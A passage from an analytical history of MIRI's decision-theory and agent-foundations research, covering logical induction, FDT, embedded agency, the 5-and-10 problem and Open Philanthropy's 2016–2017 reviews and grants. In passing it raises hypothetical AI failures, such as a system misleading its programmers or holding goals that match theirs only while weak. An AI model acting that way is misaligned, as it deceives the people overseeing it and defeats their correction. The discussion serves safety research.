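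"Logical Induction" gave an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many desirable properties follow from it. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It learns to give high probabilities to theorems that follow a recognisable pattern, often long before the theorem prover reaches them. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular one is a 7. If the price of shares in these claims stayed too low, a trader could keep buying them, about a tenth would pay out, and the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the condition rules out.

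A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" make this difficult. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

The algorithm was a precise, computable and fairly general answer to a problem known since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it is extremely slow and nobody can compute in advance how long its beliefs will take to become good.

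Logical induction also didn't provide what decision theory needed most, a way to reason about what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. Mathematicians reason in a similar way about conjectures. In 1993 they could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, they could derive anything from the assumption that it was false, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor may well assign reasonable probabilities in such a case while the question is open. But its probability for a disproved statement goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could guarantee nothing about the probabilities it would then assign on the supposition that the statement was true. They left this as an open problem, along with how to direct the algorithm's effort towards the questions that matter for a particular decision.

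### What the FDT paper claims

Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. They acknowledged that others, including Dai and several academic philosophers, had explored similar ideas, and described their contribution as a single simple rule that needs no special adjustments for each new problem. They claimed that an agent following it resists blackmail, forms successful voting coalitions and never expects to lose by learning something. The agent also does not need to bind itself in advance, because it acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting.

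They presented EDT, CDT and FDT as versions of the same calculation. Each theory tells the agent to choose the act a with the highest expected value V, but they differ in how the agent should imagine doing a:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output of my decision function = a))

Under EDT, the agent treats its own act as evidence about the world, like any other news. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. The news that the agent took the $1 suggests that it had a good reason, perhaps a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the act to a in a diagram of causes and effects and recalculates only what the act influences, so an agent that imagines taking the $1 just imagines being $99 poorer than if it took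 the $100. FDT applies the same operation to a different part of the diagram, which represents the output of the agent's decision function.

The formula is precise, but using it requires a diagram that shows what depends on the function's output. Pearl had explained how to infer a causal diagram from observations and experiments, but nobody had an equivalent method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operator that would take any mathematical statement and describe how the world would be if it were true. They said it was unclear how to define such an operator, so they assumed that the agent already has a correct diagram.

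Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't yet explain how an agent can find out which other programs, people or institutions depend on its reasoning, and how closely. This does little harm in textbook cases, where the problem description specifies who is predicting whom and a reader can draw the diagram by hand. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent would have to work out these dependencies for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem premature in listing "practical feasibility" among the theory's merits. Philosophers have raised separate objections to the theory itself.

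### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that MIRI first released in 2018, traced this gap and several others to the way standard models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains it.

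Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Standard models leave out four facts about her:

- She has no clearly defined channels for input and output, and if her world contains a copy of her, it is unclear which actions count as hers.
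- She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it.
- She can reason about herself and change herself.
- She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and those parts can work against one another.

If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither calculation ever ends. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this problem with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device. Where a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Agents in a game can then reason about one another as they would about anything else in the world, but only if they have unlimited computing power. The results on trusting a successor applied only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an outcome that is good enough.

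Demski and Garrabrant thought UDT was promising because it handles a problem in which an agent does better by keeping a secret. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to be honest. If Alice sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses 25 cents. Under UDT she keeps even a low card hidden, because that is the policy she would have chosen before the draw.

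UDT is difficult to apply because the agent must choose in advance how to respond to everything it might later observe. An agent smaller than its world will come across possibilities it had never thought of. Even when it can list them all, the number of policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation, grows very quickly with the number of observations. With two available acts and ten possible observations, the agent must compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies rather than two acts, and must do so at the start, when it knows least. Demski and Garrabrant listed combining UDT with realistic limits on logical knowledge as a major open problem.

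### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can choose badly even when it knows everything about a very simple world. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about getting more money. It is a program that can read its own source code and its world's, and the world pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

The program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 is worth less.

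1. Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
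5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument has the same structure as the proof that two FairBots cooperate. In both cases a program acts on a proof, and its action makes the proved statement true. FairBot benefits from this, but the agent in the 5-and-10 problem loses $5 and never discovers its mistake, however long it thinks, because its belief about the $10 is technically correct.

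Several obvious repairs fail or only partly work. One is to have the agent search for proofs about the payoffs of the two acts, starting with the shortest, and accept the first it finds. It then takes the $10 in this simple world, where the sensible proof is very short. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer in a more complicated world, so the agent may find one of those first.

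Another idea is to use probabilities instead of proofs. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 then has to divide zero by zero to find the expected value of taking it. Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it imagines itself broken, so it may keep turning left without ever learning what is on the right.

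The agent could also force itself to try every act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This works much better, since the agent sees what happens when it takes the $10. The method still gives the wrong answer when other people respond to the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, so she could gain by stealing as an experiment. But the interviewer would reject her if she had a regular policy of stealing, so the results of her unpredictable thefts don't show what would happen if she stole predictably.

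The problem is easy for people outside the world in question, because they can imagine putting a different agent into it. An agent inside the world can't separate itself from the rest in that way unless it already has a theory of which facts would change with its choice. FDT takes such a theory as given when it assumes a correct diagram. Demski and Garrabrant considered the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them, but objected that this wouldn't explain how people reliably take the $10.

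The banknote example mattered to MIRI's researchers because it shows that the basic idea of choosing the best act isn't yet well defined for an agent that can reason about itself, not because they expected future AI systems to get stuck on such choices. It is good evidence that the idea still needs defining, but not that a system trained by experience would need the missing theory to act well.

### How tractable the work turned out to be

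The agenda's test of tractability was whether researchers could make immediate progress, and by that test MIRI chose well. Within about five years, its researchers and their collaborators had proved substantial theorems about cooperation, logical uncertainty and mutual prediction. Most of these results came from topics related to the central question of decision theory, or from cases that avoided it.

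The question of what would follow if a program gave a different output remained open. Dai left it open in UDT in 2009. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein said recent work made them optimistic about answering it. Yudkowsky and Soares needed the answer in 2017 to construct their diagrams, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed it as a major open problem in *Embedded Agency*. Later papers stated the question more clearly, and failed attempts to fix the 5-and-10 problem ruled out some tempting answers, but nobody had shown that any method gives reasonable counterfactuals in general.

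Dai, who started UDT, argued in his 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that the theory had added to the subject's puzzles. The history of UDT supports him. It dealt neatly with counterfactual mugging, but then raised the questions of how an agent with limited knowledge can choose a policy in advance and why CDT programs can do better than TDT programs in some tournaments. New questions can be a sign of progress in a theoretical field, but a funder who wants a finished theory by a particular date has reason to worry if questions accumulate faster than answers.

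Work on embedded agency has continued since MIRI disbanded its team. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI, which Hutter invented, has the failures commonly attributed to it. They concentrated on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which removes part of the separation between agent and world. The paper is substantive progress in making the criticisms rigorous, but it is still some way from providing a model that works.

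The evidence about tractability is limited in two ways. Slow progress might partly reflect how few people worked on these problems, and the quality of the work is hard for an outsider to judge. Rice and Manheim noted in 2022 that it crosses several academic disciplines, none of which had fully evaluated it, although a large funder had commissioned outside reviews of some of the papers. Based on the results, a donor in 2018 could reasonably have expected more theorems from the programme, but had much less reason to expect that they would soon lead to a usable account of how an agent should reason about its own choices.

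## How a large funder judged the work, 2016 and 2017

The outside reviews came from Open Philanthropy, an organisation in the effective altruism movement that recommended grants for the foundation Good Ventures to make. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors in 2012. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas, and it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

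Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge it, so it organised its own review.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. None was directly about decision theory, so the review is evidence about the wider programme and its researchers, and only indirectly about decision theory. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. The funder also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who had become one of the funder's technical advisors.

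Christiano and three other advisors, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two advisors reading each. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was the programme's most substantial theorem, but it got no outside review. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it.

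Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the research was to AI risk and how much progress MIRI had made. On the forms in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), it asked outside reviewers what a paper added to existing knowledge, whether its argument was sound, and how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisors also had to say whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how the work compared with other approaches.

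The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was motivated by software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's theorems prevent a very general logical system from proving its own consistency, which makes it hard for such a program to verify a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar programmed a way around this, in which a stronger set of axioms is used to prove the consistency of a slightly weaker one, and so on for as many levels as the user chooses. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on actual self-updating software.

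The two advisors who read this paper doubted that it would matter for AI safety. One thought that developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and test their reliability by experiment, but still rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The other expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics (rules of thumb) and to use logic only when it was useful. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He agreed that, by default, people would not have a strong theoretical understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. He suspected that he and the advisors disagreed about how hard alignment would be without that understanding and about whether basic research could change which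 kind of advanced AI came first, neither of which a review of individual papers could have settled.

The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Soares conceded that two of the papers were not compelling on their own. One presented a method for keeping the probabilities of mathematical statements consistent with the logical relations between them, and the other a method for learning from patterns. The simplest versions of these methods conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Most reviewers judged the two papers without seeing logical induction, the result that made them interesting.

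The advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy nevertheless called its conclusion about the research's relevance particularly tentative. Some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

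MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that prediction was right, their lukewarm response is weak evidence against the work. But the prediction also left the funder with no obvious way to tell good research from poor. MIRI (2016) responded that the criticisms were generally reasonable.

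Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI, a third of the annual sum it had considered. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August 2016, when MIRI was operating on about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem. It also expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field, hoped for better results from a new machine-learning agenda, and wanted to compensate senior staff for their time on the review. Because it had so many reasons, we can't infer from the grant how much it valued agent foundations, let alone decision theory.

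### Dewey's version of MIRI's argument

The following year Dewey (2017), in *My Current Thoughts on MIRI's "Highly Reliable Agent Design" Work*, gave his own assessment of HRAD. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for it, and had found most of them hard to understand or unpersuasive. He settled on a simpler argument with four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
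2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers who lack such a description will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, so they should start by developing one.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI system should reason. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of it that made them confident it was aligned, but he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

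Soares thought this was a decent summary but wanted to weaken the third step. In his version, many mistakes that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He also thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to produce a system that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix in a reasonable time.

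Dewey had presented HRAD as protection against unforeseen problems. Soares said that MIRI did foresee several kinds of failure, though he did not pair each research topic with one of them. For example, a system might have a reason to mislead its programmers, or its goals might match theirs only while it was fairly weak. Soares expected a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, the central problem in MIRI's decision theory, to help people understand the first advanced systems in general. That understanding would in turn help with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

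This is a common and reasonable justification for basic science. It also makes the research harder for a funder to assess, because a result may be useful without making any particular failure less likely. One way to assess it is to ask whether similar theories have helped engineers before, and Dewey began his estimate with that question.

### From 25% to 10%

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
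| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, if people did relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", is more promising | about 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, allowing for other alignment research | about 10% |

Dewey knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He also thought HRAD's methods might need too much computing power or use concepts that fitted neural networks badly. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the AI of 2017.

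Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, and noted that machine-learning researchers still use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods. These examples show that basic theory can be useful to engineers, but none is a complete description of an ideal reasoner, the kind of theory Dewey doubted.

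Dewey's other reason for scepticism was that HRAD had few advocates in AI research, and the two concerns together led to his figure of 20%. He thought that good basic science should win over a reasonable number of outside researchers. MIRI's unusual writing style and distance from academia might have put some people off, but AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values. Dewey admitted that experts' lack of interest could be a misleading sign, since he rated MIRI's decision theory highly as philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. A commenter who studied machine learning thought that little could be concluded from AI researchers' lack of interest, because most of them had never looked at MIRI's problems.

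Dewey reduced the figure from 20% to 10% by comparing HRAD with an approach he took largely from Christiano's writing. In that approach, developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, without first defining ideal reasoning. The system could then make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also check with people in unfamiliar situations. If this approach worked, HRAD would have little to add. Dewey thought that if it didn't work, problems in earlier systems would probably alert researchers to the need for more theory, although he was fairly sure that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

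Dewey didn't get the 10% by multiplying his other figures. If HRAD could help only in the 25% of cases where nothing else looked better, his 20% would have fallen to 5%. The numbers fit together if HRAD also keeps a third of its usefulness in the other 75% of cases:

20% × (25% + 75% × 1/3) = 10%

This is only one possible reconstruction, but it fits his remark that some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for trained systems too. He also gave a lot of weight to the optimism of MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful and well informed about AI risk. He said it would be wrong to give a probability as low as 1% to their views being closer to the truth than his.

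### Had the alternative been tested as hard?

Wei Dai objected in the comments that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. He added that Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it, and that people who had looked into it had often not written down their objections. Dai considered it one of the most promising approaches, but thought it was much too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

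Christiano accepted the basic point but replied that his approach was much more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for instance, had reliability problems like those of machine-learning systems. He thought this was a good reason to work on the shared difficulties rather than on topics such as decision theory. Steinhardt added that he felt he understood Christiano's approach better than MIRI's, although Christiano had written far less to justify his. Dewey found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid than those for HRAD, even though Christiano was the only one making them.

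Dai suspected that they were easier to understand because critics hadn't yet forced Christiano to complicate them. If a human overseer forbids an effective but potentially dangerous technique, the resulting AI may fall behind rivals whose makers allow it. Supporters of the approach therefore have to explain how it would remain competitive.

Dai was right that the comparison was uneven, but correcting it doesn't change Dewey's conclusion much. In the reconstruction above, lowering the 75% to 50% raises the final figure from 10% to about 13%. Even if the alternative were worthless, the figure would be 20%, because Dewey's doubts about whether HRAD applied to real systems would remain.

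Dai's other complaint is more relevant to those doubts. He noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an alignment approach based on it. Two of the four worked at OpenAI, an AI company focused on deep learning. Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to OpenAI, apparently without consulting advisors who were similarly likely to be critical of it. A panel like this could miss a blind spot that AI researchers shared.

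Another commenter, who was critical of deep learning, replied that Christiano had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone outside the institute. Dai responded by naming others the funder could have asked, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, Vadim Kosoy and Vladimir Slepnev. Kosoy and Demski would have been awkward choices, because each had written or co-written one of the papers under review. But Open Philanthropy could have found at least one advisor more sympathetic to the programme. The omission matters more for the judgement about relevance, for which the funder relied on its advisors, than for the judgement about technical quality, which the outside computer scientists also assessed.

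### Why a 10% chance could justify some support

Dewey considered three practical matters besides the 10%. Other funders and AI researchers were unlikely to support HRAD if Open Philanthropy didn't. MIRI was also ready to use more money, whereas other technical safety work often required a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well. But HRAD did little to build the field. Dewey expected most of the value of his current grants to come from getting more people to understand both machine learning and AI risk, and HRAD attracted few machine-learning researchers.

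He concluded that Open Philanthropy should support enough HRAD research for people to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI seemed about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

A simple calculation illustrates how a small chance of success can still justify funding. The method is not Dewey's, and the numbers are invented except for his 10% and a sum close to MIRI's annual budget. Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the money spent on a line of research buys the same amount of progress. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the chance that the research helps, divided by the money already spent on it.

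| | HRAD | Other alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it helps | 10% | 40% |
| Money already spent | $2 million | $20 million |
| Relative value of the next dollar | 0.10 ÷ 2 = 0.05 | 0.40 ÷ 20 = 0.02 |

The other work is four times as likely to help, but an extra dollar does two and a half times as much good in HRAD. This advantage disappears once spending on HRAD reaches $5 million, because 0.10 ÷ 5 is 0.02, the same as for the other work. The calculation therefore supports only a modest programme.

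The result may change if HRAD is valuable only when the other work fails. The other work fails 60% of the time, so if the two succeed independently, HRAD makes a difference in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of cases. Its next dollar is then worth 0.03, still more than the other work's 0.02. But the two may tend to succeed together, perhaps because the AI systems that people could understand well enough for HRAD to apply are also the ones that other methods could align. If only 3 of HRAD's 10 percentage points fall in cases where the other work fails, its next dollar is worth 0.015 and the other work is the better use of money. The two are equal at 4 percentage points. Dewey's 10% already allowed for other research, so applying this discount to it would count that research twice.

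Field-building can also reverse the ranking. If it triples the value of a dollar spent on the other work and adds nothing to HRAD, the other work has the higher value, 0.06 compared with 0.05. This is roughly why Dewey was more enthusiastic about other research but still wanted someone to fund HRAD.

The assumption about returns favours very small fields. An idea with a 1% chance of helping and $100,000 behind it would score 0.10, twice as much as HRAD, and there are many such ideas. Theoretical research may also need several good people working together for years before it produces anything, in which case the first few million dollars could be worth less than the next few. The score is also hard to apply to decision theory, because Dewey's 10% was for a mature version of the whole HRAD programme. Decision theory would have the same score as HRAD if it accounted for a quarter of both the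 spending and the chance, but it would have no separate score if it helped only in combination with the other topics.

One commenter thought that even a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe called for as many researchers as were available. Another pointed out that Good Ventures had plenty of money and few good opportunities in AI safety, so it should fund every decent one. These are good arguments for spending money that would otherwise sit unused, but they are weaker when the scarce resource is capable researchers.

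### The larger grants that followed

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an unusually strong endorsement.

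Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A single review strongly influenced this change, which suggests that Open Philanthropy had little expert evidence. The review concerned a theorem about logical uncertainty, so it gave no new reason to expect progress on decision theory. A later renewal, which Good Ventures lists at $2,652,500 over two years, provided slightly more per year, again as general support.

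Ten years later, people still disagreed about whether MIRI should have received more money in 2016. In the comments on *What Just Happened?* (2026), a history of AI alignment by the researcher Richard Ngo, Dai argued that extra money would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. Ngo replied that the plan began with solving agent foundations, so it would have failed without doing much harm, and that if it had succeeded, MIRI would have better understood what to do next. As evidence, Dai said that MIRI had stated such a plan around 2013 and had not clearly withdrawn it. He also said a former employee had told him about a later effort to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was turning to AI with a more limited task.

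## How the research was meant to make AI safer

Dewey had struggled to find a persuasive argument that HRAD would reduce the risk from AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in *Comment on decision theory* (2018) that MIRI studied the subject because it contained several confusing topics, such as counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination between agents, that seemed to be gaps in the best available account of good reasoning. One difficulty in making the case was that outsiders could easily assume MIRI would find the correct decision theory and developers would program it into their systems. Bensinger rejected this account, writing that the aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". His explanation fits the MIRI of 2018 better than the Singularity Institute of 2009, which expected to choose its AI's decision rule itself.

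Bensinger considered counterfactual reasoning central to advanced AI. He thought that building a system without understanding such reasoning would be like building a machine to reason about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Trial and error might be enough, since evolution produced human beings without any theory. But the builders would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, judge the safety of a proposed design, or trace a fault to its cause. Building advanced AI wouldn't look like doing decision theory, just as building a rocket doesn't look like discovering the law of gravity.

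He also quoted a more mathematical version from Soares. Let f be a function that takes the AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes it. The whole AI problem is then to find an action for which f is large. Developers need a theory of logical uncertainty for the search, because no one can calculate f exactly, and they need decision theory to pick the right f. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT's function is higher for two-boxing and FDT's is higher for one-boxing. If developers pick the wrong function, a more powerful search only finds that function's maximum sooner.

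### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky made a similar case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso, who expects "spaceplanes" to develop from ordinary aircraft, questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Beth worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Pointing its nose at the Moon won't work, and neither will pointing it at where the Moon will be.

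Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach space by cannon. Beth agrees, but she uses cannonballs because people already have precise mathematics for them, whereas a rocket with varying thrust and air resistance is too complicated to prove anything about. Anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. The 5-and-10 problem has the same role in MIRI's research.

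Alfonso also suspects the institute of wanting mathematical certainty. Beth replies that a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real launch, but that engineers could add steering jets to a design that works in a vacuum and perhaps reach the Moon. She puts the chance of getting there without such a design at roughly 0%, so she isn't trying to raise a 99% chance to 100%.

Much of the real disagreement is about another of Alfonso's suggestions, that the pilot should steer back whenever the craft goes off course. Beth fears that steering fins will stop working once the rocket is high enough, but she puts off explaining why. Similarly, Dewey expected AI developers to notice faults in early systems and correct them. This approach would fail if the worst faults appeared only in systems too capable to correct. The dialogue illustrates this fear clearly but gives little reason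 to believe it is justified.

MIRI also compared AI directly to rocketry in a text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In this comparison, making AI more capable is like getting a rocket to escape velocity, deciding what AI should do for civilisation is like choosing a destination, and alignment is like knowing how to aim. MIRI thought people's understanding of alignment was still at the "what is calculus?" stage.

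The analogy illustrates what MIRI believed about the state of the field, but it isn't evidence that the belief was true. Cannonballs and rockets obey the same simple law of gravity, so studying cannonballs was a good way to learn about rockets. Critics of MIRI doubted that ideal agents and trained neural networks share any law that simple.

### Incidental utility and Wei Dai's list

Neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky spelled out how a better understanding of counterfactuals would make a system safer. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Rice (2020) found it unclear even what the two sides disagreed about, and sorted the debate into three possible arguments for making the research a top priority. Rice and Manheim later called these deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. They added a weaker argument, incidental utility, that the research does some good for AI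 safety but is not necessarily better than the alternatives.

The research could make AI safer by exposing flaws in decision procedures. A theorist finds a situation in which a procedure does badly, as CDT does in Yudkowsky's Ultimatum Game. Developers can then check for that flaw in a system they are building and repair it. The argument is most likely to fail at the checking step, because a flaw in an idealised agent may never occur in a real system. It would be much weaker if people tested capable systems for these flaws and found none that mattered, or if ordinary testing always caught them without help from the theory.

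Rice and Manheim cite Wei Dai as someone who makes this argument. In 2019 Dai explained why he was still interested in decision theory although he didn't expect people to solve it definitively. He thought the research was useful for:

- learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether real progress in decision theory is possible and what kind of thinking produces it, which would also help with ethics and with metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works;
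- understanding how AI could fail because of flawed decision procedures that it contains or carries out;
- making progress on related puzzles, such as free will, anthropic reasoning, logical uncertainty and the three topics Bensinger named;
- putting human rationality on firmer foundations.

He also said that he did not expect the research to supply a correct decision theory as the specification for a superintelligent AI, or to help prove that an AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws.

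Dai doubted that either was achievable, because any theory people devised might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, perhaps by making commitments faster. He thought a superintelligent AI should therefore use its computing power for philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, before relying on a particular one. Nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and a proposed definition might itself be flawed, so researchers can only keep searching for flaws and can never be sure they have found them all.

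A commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its own flaws if nobody could verify that it had none. The commenter accepted that an AI that would repair itself within 100 years might be safe if no one exploited it in the meantime, but saw no reason to give up on verification. Dai answered that mistakes about how to do philosophy may be easier to recover from than mistakes about decision theory, because humans plausibly have a way of doing philosophy that would correct itself until it was right, but don't seem to have a decision theory that would. He compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors directly.

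Dai said this was only a guess. If it is right, it weakens the case for decision theory as a priority, because it would be more valuable to understand how people do philosophy and to get an AI to do it well. Decision theory would then be useful mainly as an example of philosophical progress to study.

Another commenter objected that every benefit on Dai's list except the one about AI failures could justify many other kinds of research. The commenter found much of the discussion of science's replication crisis philosophically unsatisfying, and wondered whether writing about that would count as AI safety work too. The commenter added that some recognised open problems in AI safety were philosophical and would be directly useful to solve. Dai replied that he had been explaining his own interest, not arguing that decision theory should get more effort than other subjects. He said he considered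 other ways to get the same benefits only after choosing decision theory, and then added some of them to his research.

When pressed to compare, he said decision theory seemed more tractable than other philosophical problems relevant to AI, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. He reasoned that because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, people can more easily see when one is better than another and are less likely to split into camps that argue endlessly. He conceded that the lack of clear evidence of progress in recent years could count against this. His argument is also only about how easy progress would be to recognise. Having to solve many problems at once may make a good theory harder to find.

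### Deconfusion

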